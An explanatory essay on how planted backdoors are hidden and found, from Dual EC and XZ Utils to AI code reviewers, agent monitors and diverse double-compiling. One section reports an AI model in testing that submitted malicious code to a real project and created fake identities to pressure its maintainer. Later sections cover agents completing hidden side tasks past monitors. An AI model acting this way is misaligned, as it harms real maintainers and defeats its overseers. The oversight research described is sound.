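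In August 2007, Shumow and Ferguson publicly warned about Dual_EC_DRBG in a short talk at a cryptography conference, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They showed how someone who knew the secret number *d* could recover the generator's internal state. When they replaced Q with one of their own, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every trial. They also wrote that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. That November, Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007) that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST told him it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm.

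Most cryptographers then forgot about Dual EC, which was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. But dozens of commercial software libraries included it, and the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its own. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed algorithm, according to the Wikipedia article *Dual_EC_DRBG*.

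NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC as soon as the September reports appeared. On 21 April 2014, NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of its revised guidance, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence. The announcement came nine and a half years after Kelsey's email and more than six and a half years after the public warning. The final version of the guidance followed in 2015.

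Part of the delay is understandable, because suspicions of a backdoor are sometimes wrong. In the 1970s the NSA changed part of DES, an encryption standard designed by IBM, and people suspected a backdoor. Heninger's *A History of Cryptographic Backdoors* notes that the change turned out to protect DES against an attack method the public didn't yet know. A standards body that rejected every suspicious algorithm would have lost this improvement.

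But NIST could have removed the danger without knowing what the NSA intended or whether a backdoor existed. It could have generated a new Q by a public procedure, which Kelsey's slides call the "obvious choice".

Heninger says there is still no way to prove that the standard had a backdoor. Richard George, a former NSA official, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the NSA has never publicly explained the payment to RSA or the instruction to Johnson. In 2015 the NSA's research director called the agency's failure to drop Dual EC after the warning "regrettable".

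Bernstein and colleagues also worked with a larger team to test whether the weakness mattered in practice. They put their own points into the software that secures web connections and timed the attack on a 16-processor cluster. The attack took at most a few seconds against one version of RSA's library and about an hour against another.

### Someone changes the lock

Juniper Networks, which makes equipment for private company networks, began using Dual EC in its ScreenOS software in 2008. It chose its own Q and meant to pass the output through a second generator, which should have made any backdoor useless, but a programming error kept the second generator from running. In the same version, a random number that the devices send unencrypted grew from 20 bytes to 32, which is enough to recover Dual EC's state.

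In 2012 someone got into Juniper's code and replaced Q with another value. The intruder presumably knew the matching *d* and could decrypt recorded traffic. In a 2021 report quoted by Heninger, Bloomberg blamed a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Bloomberg also reported that the group returned in 2014 and added a separate backdoor that gave direct access to the devices.

According to Green's *From Heartbleed to Juniper and Beyond*, Juniper assured customers after the Snowden reports in 2013 that its use of Dual EC "shouldn't be vulnerable". By then, the altered Dual EC parameter, Q, had been in the software for about a year. On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code (Worrall, 2015, *Important Juniper Security Announcement*). Outside researchers then worked out what the code did. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz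 and colleagues) traces the ability to decrypt traffic to the change in that one parameter.

A comparison with an older version would have shown this change immediately. But Q is a long string of digits, and a reader can't tell a harmful value from a harmless one by looking at it. Green adds that government certification should have caught the flaws in these devices but didn't, because it tests each algorithm separately and doesn't test how the product uses them.

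Juniper's first patch restored its original Q. The company removed Dual EC completely only after the researchers showed that the second generator never ran.

### Ciphers weakened for export

The designers of two other systems relied on keeping the whole algorithm secret. GEA-1, a cipher from 1998, encrypted mobile data on second-generation phone networks. TEA1, from the mid-1990s, encrypts radio traffic for some police forces and for operators of railways and power grids. Both belong to standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and both are much weaker than ciphers with their key lengths should be.

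| Cipher | Stated key | Effective strength | Trying every key at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 18 minutes instead of 585 years |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | 4 seconds instead of 38 million years |

In 2011 Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette said they had reverse-engineered GEA-1 and warned that it was weak, but didn't publish the full design. Ten years later an anonymous source gave the algorithm to a team of European cryptographers, who found that two of its three internal parts together had only about a trillion possible starting states. They generated about a million random designs of the same type, and none came close to being as weak, so the weakness is very unlikely to be an accident. Heninger quotes a design requirement that the cipher be "generally exportable" under the rules of the time, which limited the strength of encryption companies could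 sell abroad. ETSI had barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the team still found it in recent models in 2021.

The weakness in the radio cipher TEA1 took longer to expose. A US diplomatic cable from 2006, which later leaked, described the encryption in a radio system meant for Iran as having less than 40 bits. But nobody outside the industry examined the cipher publicly until Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, extracted it from a Motorola radio. The company announced the weakness in July 2023, when TEA1 had been in use for more than 25 years. A separate step in the cipher shrank the key, so the weakness was easy to see once someone could read the algorithm.

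ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. That may explain the designers' choice, but customers who bought an 80-bit cipher didn't know that it had only 32 bits of strength. Unlike Dual EC, these ciphers let anyone who learned the design listen in, including criminals. Reviewers missed the weakness for two decades mainly because they didn't have access to the design.

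### A day in 2003 and five weeks in 2024

Open-source software gives reviewers the access that buyers of police radios lacked. In November 2003, someone broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux kernel's source code and added two lines to the code. The lines looked like a routine check for invalid options, but they set a value instead of comparing it, which Wheeler also found in two contest entries. They would have given complete control of a machine to any user who ran a program with an unusual combination of options.

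The developers kept the master copy elsewhere, and within about a day an automatic comparison flagged a file on the server that had changed without a matching record in the master. Nobody had to spot the missing character first; developers read the two lines after the alert and realised what they were for. Unlike the Minnesota researchers, who submitted their hypocrite commits to maintainers, the unidentified attacker bypassed review but had to leave the master copy untouched.

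The XZ Utils backdoor took far more work. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, and one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan gradually became a trusted co-maintainer and released a version containing the backdoor on 24 February 2024. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

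Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while testing database software. He noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processor time. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the backdoored version was released. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but almost none of the stable versions that companies run.

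| | Linux, 2003 | XZ Utils, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Planter's effort | A break-in and two lines of code | More than two years of useful contributions |
| What gave it away | A mismatch with the master copy | Slow logins |
| Time until discovery | About a day | 34 days after release |

In both the Linux and XZ Utils cases, the planter probably worked longer than the people who caught the backdoor. A safeguard caught the Linux backdoor and would presumably have caught any other change to that server. But Freund wasn't reviewing XZ Utils for security when he found the backdoor. The people who packaged the new release for Linux systems had already accepted it, and the planter controlled the project's reference copy. Part of the backdoor was in the release package but not in the public source code. Such packages often contain extra files, so a mismatch would have been weak evidence of tampering.

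Only someone with the secret key could trigger the backdoor, as with the signature backdoors in neural networks, so an outsider couldn't find affected machines by trying to log in. Freund found the backdoor because the extra code took time to run, a kind of clue that the proofs about undetectable leaks don't cover.

### An AI model that submitted malicious code

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven AI models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

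In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

AISI learned of this on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff looked through the model's activity, found the malicious submission and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

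AISI found no resulting harm. It concluded that the model had acted to complete its assigned task and that nobody had told it to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the challenge look impossible by the intended route, but the model also misbehaved in runs without that fault. AISI acknowledged that it should have been watching the test as it ran, and said that in several cases the outcome had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

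Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later examined the model's reasoning for the institute. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. The researchers replayed the situation offline and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person. The model often continued the attack even in cases where it said, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. The researchers concluded that it probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", and they found similar behaviour in other models.

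### What the list leaves out

| Case | Planted | First suspicion | Confirmation | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | By June 2004 | 2004–05 in the committee, 2007 in public | Press reports in 2013, still no proof | Analysis of the design, then leaked documents |
| Juniper's altered Q | 2012 | None known before the review | December 2015 | Internal code review |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | 2011 | 2021 | Analysis of a leaked algorithm |
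| TEA1 | Mid-1990s | 2006, in a diplomatic cable | July 2023 | Extraction from a radio |
| Linux kernel | November 2003 | Within about a day | Soon after | Automatic comparison |
| XZ Utils | February 2024 | March 2024 | 29 March 2024 | Slow logins |
| Mythos 5's submission | July 2026 | July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Maintainer's review and a network alert |

The delays in this table range from hours to more than 25 years, but an average would mean little because the table can include only flaws that somebody found. Drawing conclusions from only the recorded cases would be *survivorship bias*.

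The bias makes backdoors look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose planters hide 1,000 backdoors at once and each has a 10% chance of discovery every year. After ten years, people will have found about 650, which stayed hidden for an average of 4.6 years. But the average for all 1,000 is ten years. The gap is larger if some backdoors are much better hidden than others, since the best hidden may never be found and counted.

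People may also find a planted flaw and record it as a mistake. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, secretly belonged to the CIA and West German intelligence from 1970. Heninger quotes a Washington Post account in which the owners wanted any weakness that was discovered to be "easily masked as implementation or human errors". Employees had long thought that the algorithms "looked fishy", but confirmation took decades. A flaw that nobody planted can also look like a spy's work. Green describes a fixed key in the random-number generator of another network-equipment maker, Fortinet, that made its devices easy to attack. It was a test key, and the certification rules require devices to run such tests.

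Abandoned plans are also missing, and leaving them out makes reviewers look less effective. Imagine that 100 people consider planting a flaw in a well-guarded project. Ninety give up because they expect to be caught, and reviewers catch five of the other ten. Even someone who knew of all ten attempts would calculate a detection rate of 50%, although only five of the 100 plans succeeded. Nobody knows how many people looked at the Linux kernel after 2003, saw how quickly the two lines had been found, and chose an easier target, such as a compression tool with one tired maintainer.

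## AI systems tested on finding planted flaws

Real cases can't provide a detection rate because nobody knows how many backdoors reviewers have missed. Experimenters can measure one by planting the flaws themselves, and since 2024 several groups have done this to test how well AI systems find them in code.

OpenAI ran an early test of this kind, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It had trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors, who sometimes overlooked mistakes in ChatGPT's code, and it wanted models, called critics, that would point those mistakes out. To test the critics, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and recorded what each bug did. The contractors could run an early critic as they worked, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed each bug at least once in three tries. The finished critics also had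 an advantage, because they had trained on many other bugs of this kind.

The critics caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they listed fewer problems, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some of the software libraries. McAleese and colleagues add that some people could surely outperform the models.

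The critics also made more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that didn't exist. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, much like the developers in the 2013 study of human reviewers. When contractors edited a critic's list, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

These critics were based on GPT-4 and reviewed short pieces of code, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Another experiment from the same project may be more relevant today. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a hard programming problem, and the critics didn't significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because ChatGPT had made many attempts to produce the solutions, while the critic had reviewed each one only once.

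### Sixty-three flaws in 54 million lines

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested AI systems on far more code in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe it in *SoK* as the largest competition so far for systems that find and fix software vulnerabilities without human help. Experts wrote the planted vulnerabilities by hand to resemble real ones, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), and put them into real open-source programs. The teams could not intervene once they had installed their systems.

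Seven teams competed in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that their systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first counted 70 planted vulnerabilities, so some accounts give a detection rate of 77%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%.

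The 86% is a combined result, and a single system may have found far fewer. The runner-up found 28 vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*, which is at most 44% of the planted ones. If seven systems each found a quarter of the flaws, independently, the share that at least one of them found would be about

1 − 0.75^7 ≈ 0.87.

Defenders can get the same benefit by running several systems, since DARPA arranged for all seven to become open source.

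DARPA's announcement gives no false-alarm rate, but the scoring probably kept false alarms down. It rewarded systems for proving that a vulnerability existed, and anyone can check such a proof by running the program, as with a fuzzer's crashes. The scoring therefore also favoured flaws that can be proved this way. The contest used an existing fuzzing framework, so a voting program that miscounts without crashing was probably outside its scope.

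The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. This is encouraging, because the fuzzers that Bundt and colleagues tested found many planted bugs but mostly missed the known accidental ones. The systems' detection rate for accidental flaws is still unknown, though, because nobody knows how many the programs contained.

The contest also makes the argument that planting a flaw takes less labour than finding one much weaker for flaws that a machine can prove. At the Rice students' pace of 18 seconds per line, one person would need about 135 working years to read the 54 million lines of code in the final. The seven systems analysed them for $359,000, less than a cent per line, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Language models accounted for $82,000 of that and other computing for the rest. These figures exclude the one-off cost of building the systems.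 Better models should make such searches more effective.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

Many customers receive only the compiled version of a program, a file of machine instructions that lacks the names and structure that help people understand source code. In February 2026 the software company Quesma published BinaryAudit, which tests whether AI agents can find backdoors in such files.

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source network programs, such as web servers, and compiled them (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*). They then asked an AI agent with standard analysis tools whether a program contained a backdoor and, in most tasks, where it was. They made little effort to hide the backdoors and think a skilled human analyst could spot them relatively easily.

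The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same score in the November 2026 ranking on Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*. GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs, and GPT-5.2 Codex raised none. The false-alarm rate across all the models at launch was 28%.

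If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about one in 350 of that Gemini model's flags would be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex did much better, but BinaryAudit has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean programs, so raising no false alarms on it is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Because most software is safe, Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001% before anyone relies on such a tool.

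Models found far more backdoors when they reasoned for longer. GPT-5.2 Codex found only 9% at its default reasoning setting, a fifth of what it found at its highest. GPT-5.4, a newer model, went from 2% to 18%. A buyer assessing an AI reviewer's score therefore needs to know how much computing the model used, as well as which model it was.

In some cases the model found the backdoor but misjudged it. Claude Opus 4.6 once located the right function and identified that it ran commands, but treated this as a normal part of the program and never checked where the commands came from. Anthropic's automated auditor made a similar mistake with two of the company's test saboteurs.

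A conventional testing tool did better than BinaryAudit's agents, but it could compare each new version of a program with the previous one, which the agents couldn't do. In Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli's *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), the tool flagged 90% of backdoored changes and 0.2% of safe ones. If one change in 1,000 contained a backdoor, nearly a third of its flags would be correct. The test included only 13 backdoored changes, but it again shows how much a reference copy can help.

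Models from early 2026 hold the top scores on BinaryAudit, and newer ones would probably do better. The gap between how well models handle source code and compiled code may last longer. In August 2026, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* reported that AI agents still struggled with compiled programs, though they were strong at security work on source code.

### False reassurance

Source code contains comments, notes for human readers that the computer ignores. Someone who plants a flaw could add a comment saying the security team has already checked the code. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested whether such comments mislead AI reviewers. He wrote 100 code samples with one vulnerability each and gave eight models several versions of each sample that differed only in their comments.

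Without comments, the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities and the three open-source models found 53% to 72%. Misleading comments lowered a model's detection rate by at most 5 percentage points and raised it by at most 4, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6, which found half of BinaryAudit's backdoors, was one of the commercial models, so it found at least 89% of the flaws here. Access to source code probably explains some of that difference, but the models also had far less to search in Thornton's samples.

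With 100 samples, the study could easily have missed a real drop of a few points. The most elaborate comments appeared on only 30 of them. Thornton wrote the comments once, without adjusting them to any model's responses. Every sample contained a vulnerability, so the study has detection rates but no false-alarm rate.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a larger study from eight months later, reached a less reassuring conclusion. It tested AI reviewers on 916 pairs of functions from real software, each pair made up of a version with an accidental vulnerability and a repaired version. Liu and Gao gave the reviewers notes from a program-analysis tool and falsified some of them. Notes that wrongly reported a safety check as present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings about repaired code never significantly reduced accuracy, and often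 the model searched for the check reported missing and found it.

The notes contained claims about particular operations, which may be more persuasive than a general comment that the code is safe. Real functions may also be harder to judge than Thornton's samples, which would give the models more reason to rely on the notes. Other recent studies have produced conflicting results on how easily such context sways AI reviewers, so Thornton's result isn't conclusive.

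The two studies also differ on whether accurate information helps. Thornton's most effective defence was to give the models the findings of conventional analysis tools, which raised detection to 96.9%. In Liu and Gao's study, correct notes improved accuracy by only two points. The choice of samples may explain the difference. Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such tools could detect all of his vulnerabilities, so their findings could point straight to the flaw. Half of Liu and Gao's functions had already been repaired, and their notes described what the code did without saying whether it was vulnerable.

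Telling models to distrust the notes didn't reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when a model checked each note against the code in a separate step before reviewing the function. When the notes were falsely reassuring, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but another model's gain was smaller and not significant. The exact percentages will change with newer models, but separate checking should remain useful as long as models scrutinise warnings more closely than reassurances.

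### Scoring the skill gap

In most of these tests, people planted the flaws. But when one AI model reviews another's work, the reviewer may be the weaker model. The *skill gap* is how much more capable the planter is than the reviewer at the task under review. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this gap by having 14 language models play games against one another as planters and reviewers.

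They scored the models with the Elo system from chess. If the planter's score is *P* and the reviewer's is *R*, the reviewer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*P* − *R*)/400)).

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. A reviewer 200 points behind wins about 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

Each model had separate scores as a planter and as a reviewer, because a model can be better at one role than the other. It also had a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues worked out how much the scores in each game rose with general ability. They allowed for the fact that some models might be too weak to play at all and others might already be as good at the game as they could get.

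In the backdoor game, the planter alters a correct solution to a programming problem. The altered program must pass the original tests but give a wrong answer on one input the planter chooses. The planter has up to five attempts to make a working backdoor. The reviewer then judges the program five times, and the majority verdict counts.

Reviewers had the advantage overall. Even the strongest planters won only about half their games against the weakest reviewers. But general ability helped planters more than reviewers, so this advantage shrank as the models improved.

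The stronger planters did better because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the reviewer than those of weaker planters. The scores don't show this because a failed backdoor counts as a win for the reviewer. For example, a reviewer that catches half of all working backdoors would win 80% of games against a planter whose backdoors work 40% of the time, but only 55% against one whose backdoors work 90% of the time.

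Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight in the backdoor game would succeed only 10.0% of the time at a gap of 400 points in general ability, and less often at larger gaps. The estimate allows for a chain of reviews, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted reviewer of an even stronger model. Every check has to succeed, so two checks that each work 70% of the time succeed together 49% of the time. The 10.0% assumes the number of checks, one or more, that gives the best overall chance.

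The general scores of the models in the experiment ranged from 1103 to 1377 (ChatGPT-4o), so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. The 10.0% figure for a 400-point gap therefore comes from extending the fitted lines well beyond the data. The game also has no penalty for false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged every program would never lose.

The experiment is from early 2025, and models have since become much better at writing programs that work. Planters' gains in this game came mostly from writing backdoors that worked, so if nearly all their backdoors now work, they have little left to gain that way. It is unclear whether current models also hide backdoors better. Engels and colleagues say the backdoors in their test were often obvious to a human reader, so the finding that stronger models hid them no better may be out of date.

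### Monitors that watch an agent work

A *monitor* is an AI model that reviews another AI model's work for sabotage. It often has to judge a long record of actions instead of one finished program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested monitors on such records in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). An AI agent received an ordinary software or research task and a secret side task to complete without alerting the monitor. METR told the monitor about only the ordinary task. It set the threshold for flagging a run so that each monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, a rate that would be a burden in ordinary use if sabotage were rare.

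METR measured a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Monitors caught more when they had longer time horizons and less when the agents did. When the monitors couldn't see the agent's private reasoning, the ratio between the two time horizons helped predict how often the agent would succeed. A developer who upgrades the agent but keeps the old monitor should therefore expect to catch less.

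Monitors caught GPT-5, the most capable agent in the test, in an average of 52% of runs when they saw only its actions and outputs, and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. These rates count only runs in which the agent completed the side task, so unlike results from the backdoor game, they don't credit the monitor when the agent fails.

Reading the agent's reasoning helped monitors less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with GPT-5. The monitors saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may have left out useful evidence, but they also caught Claude very often without the summaries, which left less room for improvement. The benefit measured with GPT-5 should carry over to newer models only if developers let monitors read the full reasoning and that reasoning still reflects what the agent is doing.

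As in BinaryAudit, monitors sometimes noticed the relevant behaviour but judged it harmless. The strongest monitors almost always caught the more obvious side tasks, and the runs they missed were usually ones that METR thinks a person would also have found difficult.

These catch rates may overstate how often monitors would catch future agents. Nobody had trained the tested agents to conceal side tasks, and most behaved suspiciously. METR also used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and several of the side tasks were harmless, such as counting fruit. But the monitors could probably improve, since METR had done little to find the best instructions for them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says such experiments can help developers decide which safeguards they need and how cheaply they can provide them.

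Better training or organisation can make up for some of a monitor's skill gap. OpenAI's researchers estimated that an ordinary model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs as their specially trained critic. The estimate is a rough extrapolation from GPT-4-era models, but it shows that general ability can be a poor measure of how well a model reviews code. Kale, Zhang and colleagues found in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2026) that a well-organised weaker monitor can oversee a stronger agent, but that detection drops substantially when the agent knows it is being monitored.

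## What the evidence implies for weaker models watching stronger ones

A developer that doesn't fully trust its most capable AI model may use an older, less capable one to monitor its work. But skill has often mattered less than other conditions for finding planted flaws. An automatic comparison that required no understanding of code exposed the Linux backdoor in 2003, while a panel of professionals couldn't find the winning flaw in the 2022 Solidity contest.

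How much skill a monitor needs depends partly on whether judging a piece of work is easier than producing it, and AI researchers disagree about that.

### Judging work and producing it

Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment research, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. If AI safety research is similar, people can let AI systems do most of it and focus on evaluating the results.

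In one of his examples, Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Leike considers this remarkably high for so little effort, but much of it could be chance. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have agreed on about 62%. Agreement is also weak evidence that reviewers detect flaws, because two committees that both overlook a faked result can both accept the paper.

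John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the principle doesn't hold in general. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he suggests that much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper on the backdoor-detection game, stems from different views on how easy it is to check solutions. If checking is easy, people can safely delegate work to AI. Wentworth doubts that checking is easy, and thinks even ordinary household goods have faults their buyers never notice.

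These examples don't fully answer Leike's argument. A refrigerator can have faults that its owner never notices and still be far easier to assess than to build. A reviewer who asks for a program that stops doesn't have to work out whether every possible program stops, because they can reject any that doesn't obviously do so.

Neither argument settles what happens when someone hides a flaw on purpose. The maker of a mediocre refrigerator usually hasn't studied what buyers check so that it can put the fault somewhere else. Leike acknowledges this difference, noting that it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature, and that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. He also writes that if a reviewer can't safely run a program before approving it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

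That is a large concession, because a developer whose trusted model could rewrite the program wouldn't need the stronger model to write it.

How well a weaker model can check a stronger one's work also depends on the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that a sudoku can take a long time to solve but almost none to check. He also gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although someone can quickly verify that it works. But a visitor who sees photos load properly still doesn't know whether the site leaks passwords. A completed sudoku can't contain a backdoor, because the rules cover everything that matters about it. Most software has no such complete set of rules, and research plans are even further from having one.

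*Logic bugs*, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should behave, are hard to find. They rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. A reviewer can therefore make some progress by having a model look for violations directly, but the model has to work out the rules.

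A weaker monitor could also ask for help. Leike argues in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. The helper could even be a strong model that the developer doesn't trust, because the monitor can check each flaw it reports. But the monitor can't tell whether the helper has noticed other flaws and left them out. In 2022, Leike's team tried to measure the gap between the flaws models recognised and those they included in their written criticism. The gap was surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink as models grew, and those models were all far less capable than today's.

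### A second compiler that need not be better

When an agent edits existing software, the monitor can use the stored earlier version as a reference copy, as long as the agent can't alter it. A new program has no earlier version, but a reviewer can sometimes make a reference copy. The best-known method works even if the tool that makes the copy is worse than the one under suspicion.

The method is a defence against an attack on compilers. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described the attack in a 1984 lecture. He had altered a compiler so that it added a backdoor to the login program whenever it compiled that program. The compiler also passed the alteration on to new versions of itself. The source code of both programs looked clean because the malicious part existed only in the compiled files. Schneier recalled in *Countering “Trusting Trust”* (2006) that "everyone knows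 that there's no defense".

His post was about a defence. David Wheeler, who later studied the 40 vote-counting programs, had developed a few sentences by the programmer Henry Spencer into a method called *diverse double-compiling*. It requires a second compiler, which can come from entirely different people. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was supposedly made by compiling its own source code, the test has three steps:

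1. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler whose machine instructions differ from the suspect's, but which should do the same job.
2. The new compiler compiles the same source code again.
3. The reviewer compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect is clean, the two files should be identical, because two compilers that do the same job have translated the same source code. If the suspect contains a hidden backdoor, the rebuilt version won't, and the files will differ. In his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler extended the method to compilers built by a different compiler. He formally proved that it works under its stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small one that he had deliberately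 corrupted.

The second compiler does not have to detect backdoors. Wheeler explains on his web page about the method that this compiler can be slow, produce slow programs or lack most of the features people want. It could even be malicious, as long as nothing in it affects this test. The reviewer can pick it after the planter has acted, or write one, so the planter would have to corrupt every compiler a reviewer might choose.

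The result depends on several assumptions:

- The second compiler can handle the source code in the first step.
- Neither it nor anything else involved in the test, such as the operating system, contains a hidden part that would change the result.
- The new compiler is deterministic, so that it produces the same file every time from the same source code. The second compiler doesn't have to be.
- The reviewer has the exact source code and settings that supposedly produced the suspect.

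A match shows only that the compiled file corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read the source code, which could itself contain a backdoor. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added usage reporting to the programs it compiled. His method wouldn't normally detect that, because it doesn't check whether people would approve of what the source code does.

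Independence is also a matter of degree. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler that others can use as a trusted starting point, got identical files on three versions of Linux and later with another compiler. Wheeler welcomes this but says it adds only limited confidence, because the first three tests all used versions of GCC and shared many other components. Two AI models from the same company may likewise share blind spots, so a monitor from a different developer could be more useful than one would expect from its general ability. None of the experiments on monitors described so far tested this.

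Because of a mistake in Thompson's code, his backdoored compiler grew by one byte each time someone recompiled it. The people using it noticed the growth and experimented until the backdoor could no longer copy itself, though Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had broken. Wheeler warns against relying on people who plant backdoors to make such mistakes.

A weaker AI model can apply the same idea to any task with a single right answer. If a stronger model reports the result of a statistical analysis, the monitor can run the agreed steps on the original data and compare the numbers. The monitor may be slower, but it doesn't have to guess where someone might have tampered. The idea works badly for tasks with many acceptable answers, because a mismatch is then normal and is only weak evidence of tampering. Two honest models asked to write the same program will write different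 ones, and two honest training runs usually end with different weights.

### When the stronger model has to prove its work

A developer can also shift most of the reviewer's work to the stronger model by requiring it to write a proof that a machine can check. The proof spells out every step in a formal language, and a small program called a *kernel* checks that each step follows from the ones before it. This check doesn't require understanding why the argument works.

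The difference in effort can be enormous. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians needed months to verify the first proof, by Andrew Wiles, which was 129 pages long. No person could sensibly read 13 million lines, but no one needs to, because a sound kernel will reject any proof that contains a false step, however cleverly the model disguised it.

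In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program-verification company, reported using the same approach on 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs had previously taken experts years. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, and Claude proved that 239 of them would never crash, corrupt memory or fail an internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. A kernel checked the proofs, and the project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

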